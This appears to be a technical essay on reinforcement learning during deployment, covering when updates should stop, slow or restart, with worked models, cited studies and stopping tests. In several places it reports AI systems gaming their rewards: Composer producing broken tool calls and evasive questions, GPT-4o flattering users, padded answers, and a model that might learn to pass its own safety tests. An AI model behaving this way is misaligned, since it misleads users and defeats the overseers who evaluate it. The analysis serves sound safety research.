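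Tab's reward also doesn't penalize the model for staying silent, and this works as intended. The reward pushes the model to make fewer suggestions only until the remaining ones have a better than 25% chance of acceptance, whereas Composer's reward had no such stopping point.

A test for one fault can also miss the opposite fault. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists an evaluation of eager editing, which checks that the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question, so a model that never edits anything would pass.

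In these cases, online training could correct only behavior that the reward counted as a failure. CoinRun's reward counted running past the coin as a failure, so the updates could remove it. Composer's reward did not count the broken calls or the evasive questions as failures, and the updates produced them. A larger step size or a shorter cycle would only have spread these behaviors sooner. A chart of average reward would not have revealed the problem, because avoiding negative rewards raises the average. Cursor needed a measurement outside the reward, such as the share of responses that contain an edit.

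Jackson and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such faults because real users complain when a model cheats, whereas a simulator gives it a higher score. Each attempt to exploit the reward then becomes, in effect, a bug report. This is a good argument as long as the complaint reaches someone. But Cursor's data pipeline discarded the evidence of the broken calls, and the questions left users with no bad code to reject.

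Simulated training produces similar faults, so live users are not the only cause. While training Composer 2, the team saw the model leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal, and sometimes added rewards to stop these habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a model that had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of it from a leftover cache file.

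Cursor also changed the training signal in Composer 2.5 to target individual bad tool calls. One failed call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward, so the reward is a poor guide to where the mistake was. Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the mistake occurred and records how the hint changes the model's word probabilities. It then trains the model to give the changed probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

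A corrected reward changes the policy only through further updates, so recovery takes time. Suppose the policy had come to attempt tasks with a 20% success rate only one time in ten. In the two-choice model with a step size of 0.1, bringing attempts back to one in two takes about 330 updates under the new rule. The same recovery takes about 1,330 updates for tasks with a 5% success rate. Restoring a version from before the fault and continuing training with the corrected reward would avoid most of this delay.

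### Why OpenAI restored an earlier model

OpenAI's remedy for the flattering GPT-4o was to restore the earlier version, starting three days after the release reached all users.

OpenAI says that its offline tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the positive signals from users. Jackson and colleagues' argument fails in a case like this, because many users did not mind the flattery and some gave it a thumbs-up.

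Going back to the old model needed no new reward, but it also removed everything else in the update, including changes meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data. The fix lasted because GPT-4o was not being updated continuously from live conversations. A system like Composer can also return to an earlier version within hours, but if its updates then resume with the same reward, it will learn the same fault again.

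## What happens if the updates are left running?

A policy that keeps updating after its failure has been corrected can adapt as its environment changes, unlike a frozen one. But the updates also keep eroding skills that live experience doesn't exercise, and they train the policy to exploit any errors in the reward. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends mainly on how fast the environment changes and how far the operator can trust the reward.

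### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues make the fullest case for permanent learning. They argue that a policy faces four kinds of change after deployment, and judge how strongly each affects three kinds of system.

| Source of change | Example | System it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own actions | A recommender alters its users' tastes | Lyft's matching, where each trip moves a driver |
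| The environment | Seasons pass and hardware wears out | Robots trained in a simulator |
| The goal | Regulators or managers change what counts as good | Cursor Tab, though other changes matter more there |
| Novelty | Situations arise that training never included, including rare disasters | Cursor Tab, which keeps meeting unfamiliar code |

The argument is that most deployments are too complicated for a network of limited size to represent the best policy, or to find it in the time available, so no fixed setting of the weights stays best. If a trustworthy reward keeps arriving, the agent can use it to improve on its current weights, and an agent that ignores it will perform worse than it could.

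The underlying definition comes from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. To make this exact, they start from a set $\Lambda_B$ of fixed policies, for example all those that one network can represent with different weights. An agent $\lambda$ has settled if, after some history $h$, it acts like a single member of that set forever:

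$$\exists h\;\;\exists \lambda_B\in\Lambda_B\;\;\forall h':\quad \lambda(hh')=\lambda_B(hh').$$

Here $h'$ is any continuation of $h$. The problem is continual if none of the best agents ever settles, which implies that no policy in the set is optimal.

Abel and colleagues tested agents in a grid with ten possible layouts of walls and rewards. At each step the layout had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching, and the agents could not see which layout was current. Over 250 runs, an agent that kept its step size at 0.1 earned more reward on average than one that annealed it to zero. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the annealed agent ends up with one policy for ten layouts. Both agents used Q-learning, not a policy gradient.

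Continued learning can help even when the environment never changes. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) showed this for a small prediction problem and for the board game Go. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes experiments of both kinds in more detail. In the prediction task, an agent wanders at random among 20 places, ten black and ten white, and sometimes looks at the colour. It has one weight $w$ with which to predict the chance of seeing black, $y=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The best fixed prediction is 50%, which gives an average loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. A tracking agent instead moves its weight after every look:

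$$w \leftarrow w+\alpha\,(s-y),$$

where $s$ is 1 for black and 0 for white. With $\alpha=8$, a single look at black moves the prediction from 50% to 98%. That is usually right at the next look too, because the agent moves only one place at a time. With the best step size, the average loss fell to 0.10 for an agent that looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 at 50% and 0.45 at 20%. Very large steps did worse than the fixed prediction, because the agent became so sure of its last observation that each change of colour cost it dearly.

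The Go agent, playing on a 5-by-5 board, learned from scratch in each game by simulating play from the positions it reached. It still won most of its games against an agent that had learned one fixed way of evaluating positions. An agent that combined a lasting memory with a quickly changing one was stronger than either.

These gains exist because recent experience predicts the next few moments well. This is more true of a robot on one factory floor than of a shared model, where every batch mixes requests from many unrelated users. A shared model can follow slow changes, such as the spread of a new software library, but it cannot track any single user because its updates average over all of them.

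### A pendulum that rusts

Behdin and colleagues tested a slow change of this kind. In their Rusting Pendulum, a motor has to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there while friction at the hinge builds up, at first slowly and then faster. The agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they copied its policy and ran the copy without updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting one, the copies got worse as the friction became too strong for the pushes they had learned, while the agent that kept learning stayed near the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

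The experiment isolates the benefit of continued learning and leaves out most of its drawbacks. The rust only increased, so forgetting how to move a clean hinge did no harm. The simulator's reward was exact. The agent learned action values with a linear function of fixed features, which is less prone to interference than a deep network. The researchers also never retrained the frozen copies, though a real operator would.

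Behdin and colleagues limit their claim in other ways besides requiring a trustworthy reward. They accept periodic retraining as a way to keep learning, and object mainly that people decide when it happens. In a footnote, they allow that an agent that stays within a small distance of one policy may count as settled. Operators usually accept a range of competent performance. A policy that corrects a failure and then hardly changes could therefore satisfy Behdin and colleagues, as long as its performance stays in that range.

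The conclusion also depends on which policies count as fixed. Abel and colleagues prove that a problem can be continual for one choice of $\Lambda_B$ and not for another, though they argue that the available network and computing budget usually determine the choice. A pendulum controller with fixed weights could still adapt to friction if it remembered how the rod responded to its last few pushes, because it could estimate the friction and push harder. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a language model's limited context can replace weight updates in this way.

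### What the extra updates cost

Suppose instead that the deployment is not changing and the operator only wanted to remove one failure. The table extends the earlier CoinRun example, in which the live levels contain no enemies and interference from the correction ($\kappa=-\tfrac12$) gradually reduces the policy's dodging from an initial 95%.

| Probability of heading for the coin | Updates in this stage | Dodging at the end | Points of dodging lost per point gained on the coin |
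|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 1,082 | 66% | 0.6 |
| 50% to 90% | 133 | 39% | 0.7 |
| 90% to 99% | 949 | 16% | 2.5 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 9,046 | 6% | 12 |

Raising the coin rate from 90% to 99% takes about 950 updates and cuts dodging from 39% to 16%. Each further point on the coin comes with a larger loss of dodging because the coin rate is a logistic function of the coin logit. The last two stages raise that logit by nearly the same amount, 2.4 and 2.3, but the second gains only a tenth as many coins.

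Whether an update is worthwhile then depends on how often the old situations come back. If both skills earn the same reward, the updates from 90% to 99% do more harm than good once situations that need dodging are about 40% as common as misplaced coins. For the updates from 1% to 50%, that threshold is 1.7 times as common. The harm doesn't show up in the live reward, because that reward comes from levels without enemies and rises throughout.

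Freezing the policy at 90% would leave one misplaced coin in ten uncollected, but it would also prevent further updates from interfering with the corrected behaviour and causing a relapse.

### When the reward is only roughly right

The reward in these examples was correct, but a live reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the assumption behind training on a proxy, which is that raising the average of a good proxy should also raise the average true reward. Over-optimization begins when this stops being true, and the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

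A chatbot with three kinds of answer shows how this can happen after a successful correction. Poor answers have a true reward and a proxy reward of 0. Good answers have 1 for both. Padded answers, which are long and confident but useless, have a true reward of 0, but the proxy overrates them at 1.2. The chatbot starts with 89% poor answers, 10% good and 1% padded. Suppose that each update multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{0.1\,r}$, where $r$ is its proxy reward, and then rescales the three probabilities to add up to one. (A variant called the natural policy gradient does this.)

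| Updates | Good answers | Padded answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 75% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 57% | 42% | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 15% | 85% | 1.17 | 0.15 |

Good answers have a proxy reward of 1, so their share grows while the policy's average is below 1 and shrinks once the average passes 1, at about update 50. By then the updates have removed most of the poor answers, and the main remaining difference in proxy reward is the 0.2 by which the proxy overrates padding. An operator who leaves the updates running gets all the damage from an error of this size, most of which they could avoid by stopping when the failure has cleared.

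A flawed proxy doesn't always lead to such a decline. If the proxy had rated padding at 0.8, the policy would eventually have favored good answers. If it had overrated every answer by the same amount, it would still have ranked them correctly, and further updates would have done no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and reports several possible courses for the true reward, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

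*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO for 476 steps, and accuracy fell early. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 examples, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so only a very tight limit on divergence could have prevented the early fall.

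Another reason to measure specific failures separately is that overall success can rise while one kind of mistake becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) found this in robot policies trained on a reward model that judged images, when it checked the results against the simulator's true state. The tasks depended on directions in space and on telling objects apart by colour, which vision-language models do badly.

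According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between proxy and true reward grows with the strength of optimization. Retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows this over-optimization but does not stop it, and each round helps less than the one before. Learning in deployment has the advantage that live users constantly supply new judgements, but this helps only if their reactions reflect the fault.

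### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found such a loss in GPT-style models trained on ordinary text. Larger models lost plasticity later, but the amount of training before the loss appeared grew less than proportionally with model size. The paper also found signs of the loss when the mixture of training data stayed constant, so it doesn't require changing data, although it matters most when the data do change. The models were trained with supervised learning, and the result may not carry over directly to policy gradients.

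*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence, from language models that went on to reinforcement learning. They improved little if they had first received too much supervised fine-tuning. The overtrained models were hard to train further because they were too confident in their choice of words and small changes to their weights had large effects. A method called Rejuvenation restored their plasticity while keeping useful behaviour from the fine-tuning, and it consistently improved the results of later reinforcement learning in mathematics and agent tasks.

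In the two-choice model, overconfidence alone slows the next correction. If the reward gap reverses, the choice a policy has learned becomes the wrong one. By the earlier figures, a policy that had made that choice 90% of the time then needs 133 updates to make the other choice half the time, while one that had made it 99.9% of the time needs 10,128. Updates made while the rewards are stable increase the policy's confidence, so it responds more slowly to the next change. This weakens the case for constant updating in deployments that change now and then, which is where constant updating is most attractive. The entropy bonus helps by capping the policy's confidence, but it also causes permanent mistakes.

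No study cited here followed a deployed policy through months of policy-gradient updates and measured its plasticity along the way.

### Learning from its own output

An on-policy learner produces its own training data, so a bad update can lead to worse data and then to worse updates. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) measured this kind of loop in language models trained by self-supervision, where each update made the model better at predicting text it had just processed. The training used no reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about policy gradients.

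Each model first read about 8,000 tokens of a book and then wrote 105 passages of about 1,000 tokens. After each passage, the model updated some of its weights on what it had written. A control model wrote and read its own passages in the same way but discarded the updates. The researchers periodically tested both on human-written passages from later in the same book.

Keeping the updates instead of discarding them raised the prediction loss by 3.01 nats in the smallest model, labelled 125M. A nat is a unit of logarithmic loss, and an increase of 3.01 nats means that the model gave the correct next token about one twentieth as much probability as it did without the updates, as a geometric average. The increase was 6.00 nats in the 760M model and 0.40 nats in the 3B model, but the larger models had different training histories, so these figures do not show how the damage changes with size.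 The two versions stayed close early on and separated only after many updates, so a short trial would have missed the problem.

The researchers then broke the loop by having a frozen copy of the original model write all the passages and a second copy learn from them. This removed 98.3% of the damage at 125M and 98.8% at 760M. The second copy's weights moved further from their starting point than the weights in the closed loop had, so the size of the change did not cause the damage. In the closed loop, the text ended up almost entirely repetitive.

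The formula for the policy gradient helps to explain why the loop can be harmful and how a reward could protect against it. If a model samples from all possible outputs and trains on whatever it produced, the average first-order update is zero, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. Luo and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, a set $A$ that contained about 95% of the probability. The average update then points in the direction

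$$\nabla_W \log \sum_{x\in A} p_W(x),$$

where $W$ stands for the weights and $p_W(x)$ for the probability of token $x$. This gives the likely tokens still more probability. Sampling from all tokens cut the damage to 1.45 nats but did not remove it, and the loss was still rising at the end, so this push is only part of the explanation.

When all outputs earn the same reward, a policy gradient with an accurate baseline produces no update, so the policy would stop changing. This protection depends on an accurate reward, because training also makes outputs that a faulty reward overrates more common in the next batch.

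### Checking each update before keeping it

Luo and colleagues also tested ways to break the loop without a separate frozen writer. Smaller updates reduced both the damage and the benefit of learning from real text. Resetting the weights every eight passages removed 94.2% of the damage but kept only 44.1% of the benefit. Mixing in human-written passages worked well if they were evenly spaced. When they made up 31% of the stream, about 6% of the damage remained, compared with about 60% when the same amount of real text came in bursts.

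Their main remedy, Settlement, tests an update $\delta$ on an independent real passage $q$ before keeping it. With $L(q;W)$ as the loss on that passage, the method keeps the update only if

$$L(q;W)-L(q;W+\delta)\ge 0.$$

Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates from generated text at 125M, and the final loss was only 0.07 nats above the control's. On a stream of only real text, it accepted 89 of 113 updates and kept the benefit of learning.

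Updates that look safe one at a time can do harm in combination. All 113 real-text updates passed when each was compared with the same starting weights, but applying them together raised the loss by 1.09 nats. An operator who checks a live policy should therefore test each update on top of those already accepted.

Two further experiments trained agents on their own actions. One used a 4-billion-parameter agent in WebShop, a simulated online store, and its check compared average reward on a few validation tasks. The other used a 27-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, where the agent completes household tasks through text commands, and its check compared the number of validation tasks completed.

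| Updates kept | WebShop: purchases that fully met the request | WebShop: average reward | ALFWorld: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 0.33 | 82.1% |
| All | 10.5% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Those that passed the check | 18.5% | 0.38 | 83.8% |

In WebShop, keeping every update raised the average reward, but fully successful purchases became rarer. In ALFWorld, two of the three runs that kept every update completed none of the 134 tasks in the unseen set. This happened even though the update size had been halved from a still larger setting.

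For these agents, the check prevented the collapse but gave no reliable gain over leaving the weights alone. The 1.7-point difference on ALFWorld is small compared with the standard deviation of 5 points across the three checked runs. Each decision also required running 20 extra tasks with the current model and 20 with the candidate. The WebShop gain is larger relative to its variation, but the tasks used for the check could overlap with those used for the final score. A policy gradient with an informative reward might gain more, but this study did not test one.

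### Evaluations that go out of date

Leaving the updates running also makes developers' pre-release safety tests less reliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that evaluators test a fixed model, while users of a model that keeps learning interact with a series of different ones. Safety training usually comes last, so no later training can undo it if the model is frozen. Live updates change the same weights afterwards, so they could undo it.

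In one of the post's examples, a coding assistant refuses a risky request, and the user then explains that it is for legitimate security work. Most such users tell the truth, so a model that learns from their satisfaction refuses less and less, even without an attack. In the two-choice model, suppose that 95% of these users are honest and that the reward is 1 for helping an honest user, $-c$ for helping a dishonest one, and 0 for refusing. Helping then earns $0.95-0.05\,c$ on average, so the updates favour refusal only if $c$ is above 19, and satisfaction ratings don't include this penalty.

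Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, examined how well learned rules of conduct survive later training that rewards only the task. In their model, copies of an agent reproduce when they take the rewarded action, and the agent bases its choices on how often each action has been rewarded. In a simplified version, an agent follows a rule 90% of the time if doing so earned the reward in 900 of its 1,000 past experiences. Its violations rise from 10% to 25% after 200 task-only experiences and to 50% after 800. If it starts with ten times as much experience in the same proportions, reaching 50% takes 8,000. An agent that remembers only its latest 1,000 experiences reaches 50% after about 445, however long its earlier training lasted.

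Deep training in good conduct therefore slows the loss of a rule but does not prevent violations while the rule is being lost. Brennan and colleagues also consider a hard prohibition, which later experience cannot undo even if the prohibition is mistaken. Their evidence is theory and experiments with small networks, and they do not claim that language models work the same way. Interference could make the problem worse, since it can weaken a rule without any experience that bears on it.

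Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing a policy isn't a safe alternative. The four kinds of change they describe affect a fixed policy too, so it either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. They add that continued learning could help a system adapt to new safety rules.

A frozen policy's overall performance can also change after deployment, but across the situations that evaluators have tested, only the frequency of each situation changes, and an operator can estimate that from live traffic without running new tests. When a policy keeps learning, its failure rate within each situation changes too, so each update makes the old test results less reliable. This difference matters least in situations that nobody tested, where neither kind of policy comes with a guarantee.

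The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests responses including a limit on how far a model may drift before a new evaluation, logs of what it has learned, and separate weights for safety behaviour. It also warns that continuous testing could become part of the training data, so that the model learns to pass the tests. Releasing each new version only after it has passed a test suite, as Cursor does with Composer, gives evaluators a fixed model to examine for a few hours. The tests must then finish within each cycle, and results from slower ones, such as expert attempts to extract dangerous information, will apply to a version that users no longer have.

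## When should the updates stop, slow down or start again?

If the aim is to remove one failure, the updates should run at full speed until the failure is rare, because slowing down too early can leave it in place permanently. They should then slow down so that noise doesn't undo the correction. They should stop once a frozen copy of the policy has passed one test on the failure and another on its old skills, and start again if failures become common.

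### What the step size does near a solution

The theory of step sizes is part of stochastic approximation, the study of how to solve an equation when only noisy samples are available. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) credits Robbins and Monro with introducing stochastic approximation. Policy-gradient training is an example because each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient.

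Suppose one weight is at a distance $x$ from the value that training is heading for. Each update removes a fraction $\alpha a$ of that distance, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $a$ is the strength of the pull, and adds noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$x \leftarrow (1-\alpha a)\,x + \alpha\,\varepsilon.$$

The starting distance shrinks exponentially, but fresh noise arrives with every update, so $x$ never settles at zero. Its variance approaches

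$$\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{a\,(2-\alpha a)} \approx \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2a},$$

which is roughly proportional to the step size. The same pattern holds much more generally. With a constant step, the weights keep moving around the solution with a fixed distribution, as *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms* (2021) describes. *How Accurately Can a Gaussian Approximate Stochastic Approximation Iterates?* (2026) finds an error with a part that decays exponentially and a remainder of about $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

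Annealing removes the remainder if the step sizes $\alpha_k$ meet the two Robbins–Monro conditions:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition lets the weights travel any distance, and the second keeps the total noise finite. Steps proportional to $1/k$ meet both. *Markov Chain Variance Estimation* (2024) derives error bounds for shrinking and constant steps on one estimation problem. With steps that shrink like $1/k$, the squared error also falls like $1/k$, while with a constant step it stops falling at a level proportional to the step size.

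In a newly corrected policy, the floor appears as occasional periods of worse performance. Suppose the logit for the right action is centred on 4.6, which gives a failure rate of 1%, and a penalty like EWC pulls it back there with strength $a = 0.1$. Suppose also that the noise gives the logit a standard deviation of 1 when the step size is 0.1. In the table, a dip is a logit two standard deviations below the centre, and the last column shows how quickly the policy would follow a change in the logit's best value.

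| Step size | Standard deviation of the logit | Failure rate in a dip | Updates to cover half the distance to a new solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.9% | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.9% | 693 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.2% | 6,931 |
| $10/k$, after 10,000 updates | 0.14 | 1.3% | 10,000 |

The annealed policy becomes steadier and slower to adapt with each update. After a million updates, it would need another million to move halfway to a new target.

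Without the penalty, hardly anything pulls the logit back once failures are rare, and the noise accumulates as a random walk. At a step size of 0.1, the logit's standard deviation reaches 2 after about 200 updates. At 0.01, that takes about 20,000 updates. The smaller step size makes this drift take a hundred times as long but a correction only ten times as long, which is the main reason to reduce the step size after a success. If the interference is steady, a smaller step size only delays the damage.

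Annealing the step size before the correction has happened is a serious mistake. In the two-choice model with a reward gap of 1, raising the probability of the better choice from 1% to 50% requires step sizes that add up to about 108. With steps of $1/k$, the sum grows only logarithmically and would reach 108 after about $10^{47}$ updates. With steps of $1/k^{0.6}$, it would take about 13,000. Both schedules satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, which guarantee that the policy eventually gets there but don't limit how long it takes.

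### Rules for stopping and slowing down

Operators have several rules to choose from, and most of them rely on a quantity that is hard to know during a deployment.

| Rule | When the updates stop or slow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | After a set number of updates | The right number depends on how rare the right action was |
| Limit on KL divergence | When the policy has moved a set distance from the original | Counts repair and damage alike |
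| Early stopping against an imperfect reward | When further reward requires too much change in behaviour | Needs a bound on the reward's error |
| Annealing on success | As the measured failure rate falls | Makes the last part of the correction very slow |
| Self-adjusting steps | When successive updates disagree | Consistent damage looks like progress |
| Testing each update | Whenever an update fails the test | Small tests miss small losses |

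**A fixed budget** of updates is the simplest rule. In the two-choice model with the usual settings, 1,215 updates take a policy from 1% to 90%. The same budget takes a policy from 10% to 99%, but a policy that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.11%. Overshooting also does harm in the example where correcting the coin weakens dodging. Dodging is at 68% when the faster policy reaches 90%, and has dropped to 39% by the time that policy reaches 99%.

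**A limit on KL divergence** has to be loose enough to permit the correction. Raising the right action from 1% to 90% moves the policy by 3.8 nats in the situation that triggers the failure, averaging over the new policy's actions. If 5% of live episodes contain that situation, the average over all episodes is 0.19 nats. A limit that loose would also allow a skill needed in the other 95% of episodes to fall from 95% to 76%, even if the failure were not corrected at all. Setting separate limits for the triggering situations and the rest avoids this problem, provided the operator can tell them apart.

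**Annealing on success** ties the step size to the failure rate. Suppose the step shrinks in proportion to the failure rate once failures drop below half of the triggering episodes. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% then takes 357 updates instead of the 133 needed with a fixed step, and going from 90% to 99% takes about 25,700 instead of 949. In return, the step at 99% is a fiftieth of its original size, and it grows again automatically if the policy relapses. Cutting the step once, after the policy reaches the target, gives most of the stability without the long delay, but an operator must reverse the cut by hand after a relapse.

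**Self-adjusting steps** don't use the failure rate. One family of methods raises a weight's step size when successive updates push the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they alternate. This works well when the alternation is due to noise. But interference and an exploited reward also push weights in the same direction every time, so the method would speed them up.

The common optimizer Adam scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, but the base learning rate still matters a lot. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, on its own output at a base rate of 0.0001, its prediction loss on human-written text rose by 1.23 nats. At 0.00001 it rose by 0.03, too small to tell from zero. Training on real text lowered the loss by 0.168 nats at the higher rate and 0.139 at the lower one, so the tenfold cut kept about five sixths of the benefit.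 This is direct evidence that slowing down can remove most of the harm while keeping most of the learning, although the training was self-supervised and a much longer run at the lower rate might still have accumulated damage.

**Testing each update** on independent data, like the Settlement check described earlier, guards against sudden damage but is weak against slow damage. If an update doubles a failure rate from 1% to 2%, a 20-run test has a 33% chance of showing at least one failure, compared with 18% for an unharmed policy. Catching such a change four times out of five takes about 800 runs, even when the operator knows the old rate exactly.

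### Early stopping against an imperfect reward

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated environments such as gridworlds and random decision problems (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They optimized a proxy for the true reward harder and harder, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose and then fell.

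Their stopping rule comes from a geometric picture that represents a policy as a list $\eta$ of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so a reward function acts as a direction in the space of such lists. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it meets a limit, such as an action it already takes every time, and then moves it along that limit, which may lead away from the true reward.

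Suppose the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$. The rule stops training at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert.$$

$J_1$ is the expected proxy return, and $M$ removes the parts of the reward that no change of policy can affect. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour, and $\lVert MR_1\rVert$ is its maximum. Their ratio is the cosine of the angle between the policy's movement and the proxy. The true reward may be at an angle of up to $\theta$ from the proxy, so the movement could lower the true reward once the two angles total more than 90 degrees. Training therefore stops when the gain falls below 17% of the maximum if $\theta$ is 10 degrees, or below 50% if $\theta$ is 30 degrees.

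In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also gave up, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment, though less when the proxy was close to the true reward. It gives up reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even though the actual one usually would not.

The rule can be strict enough to prevent any training, as it is for the chatbot with poor, good and padded answers. The angle between the chatbot's proxy and its true reward is 69 degrees, so the rule requires 93% of the maximum gain, and the first update achieves only 84%. Without the rule, the first 50 updates raised the average true reward from 0.10 to 0.75. An operator who could have people judge a few hundred answers every ten updates would do much better by stopping when those judgements started to get worse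 than by not training at all or by training with no stopping rule.

The rule's guarantee also disappears if the real angle is larger than the operator's bound. The frequencies in $\eta$ are hard to compute for a large system, although Karwowski and colleagues note that sample runs can approximate them. Their experiments used exact planning in small environments, whereas policy gradients would add noise. They suggest that the rule could instead show when training needs more information about the true reward. For a deployed policy, its best use is probably as a signal to collect new human judgements before training continues.

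### A test for stopping

An operator who wants to know whether a correction has succeeded can count trials without a failure. If the policy fails with probability $f$ each time the triggering situation arises, it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing with probability $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that $f$ is below 1%, the operator needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

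so 299 trials, or about 300. For other rates, a good approximation is 3 divided by the rate. If the situation arises in 5% of live episodes, 300 trials take about 6,000 episodes. If the operator can recreate the situation, 300 staged episodes are enough.

The test is harsh on good policies. One that really fails once in a thousand times still has a 26% chance of failing somewhere in 299 trials. Allowing a few failures fixes this at the price of a longer test:

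| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Live episodes, if 5% trigger the failure | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5,980 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 9,460 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 12,560 | 97% | 39% |

The operator has to choose the number of allowed failures before starting. Extending a failed test until it passes destroys the 95% confidence.

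All the trials must also use the same weights, because successes by earlier versions are poor evidence about the last one. At 64 episodes per update, a live test of 6,000 episodes would span more than 90 updates, so the operator has to freeze a copy and test that. Testing a new copy after every few updates gives an inadequate policy more chances to pass by luck. A policy that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. Keeping the overall risk at 5% across those 20 tests takes about 600 trials per test.

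Staged trials need to differ from one another and cover the different contexts in which users encounter the situation. If a policy always takes its most probable action, running it 300 times in the same CoinRun level gives the same result each time, so the 300 runs amount to one trial.

This test does not measure whether the policy can still dodge enemies, so a second test should use situations from the original training. It should check that the success rate has not dropped by more than a set margin. If the original policy succeeds 95% of the time and the margin is 2 points, the test needs about 1,500 episodes per version to give an unharmed policy an 80% chance of passing. Running both versions on the same situations reduces the number of episodes needed. If their results differ in only 3% of situations, about 460 situations are enough. Each important skill needs its own set of situations.

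Each new release should be compared with the original policy as well as with the previous release. Fifty successive losses of 0.2 points add up to 10 points, but a test that allows a 2-point drop between consecutive releases would not flag any of them.

### Starting again

A policy that passes both tests can stay frozen until its failures become more common. One workable rule is to resume updates when the latest 300 triggering episodes include eight or more failures. A given set of 300 will meet that threshold about 1% of the time if the true failure rate is still 1%, and 98% of the time if the rate has risen to 5%. If one live episode in 20 is a triggering episode, collecting 300 takes 6,000 live episodes. Cursor Tab handles that many requests in under two seconds. A robot that completes 100 tasks a day would need two months, so its operator should run staged trials as well.

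Freezing the weights also makes the alarm easier to interpret, because the cause must then be in the environment or in the mix of situations. A slow drift may have no clear starting point, as the change detectors for computer systems showed, but counting failures doesn't require one.

Before restarting, the operator has to restore the step size, or the new correction will be slower in proportion.

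Old data is useful only where the environment still behaves as it did when the data was collected. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies a series of deployments between which a small share of the rewards and of the environment's responses may change. Learning from scratch after each change wastes observations that are still valid, while pooling all the data biases the estimates for whatever has changed. The paper's algorithm chooses how much old data to use separately for each action in each situation. It starts with the newest observations and adds older deployments one at a time, as long as a single average reward remains consistent with all of them. It then does the same for the environment's responses.

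If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the entries changes each time, the algorithm needs to keep only about $1/\varepsilon$ past deployments, for example 100 when 1% changes. Over many deployments, its average shortfall from the best policy is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/H}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of observations per deployment. This result covers small problems with known change points and an exact planner, so it does not apply directly to a neural network trained by policy gradients. The idea still applies to replay and anchors. Before a restart, operators can drop stored situations whose recorded reward no longer matches what the same action gets now.

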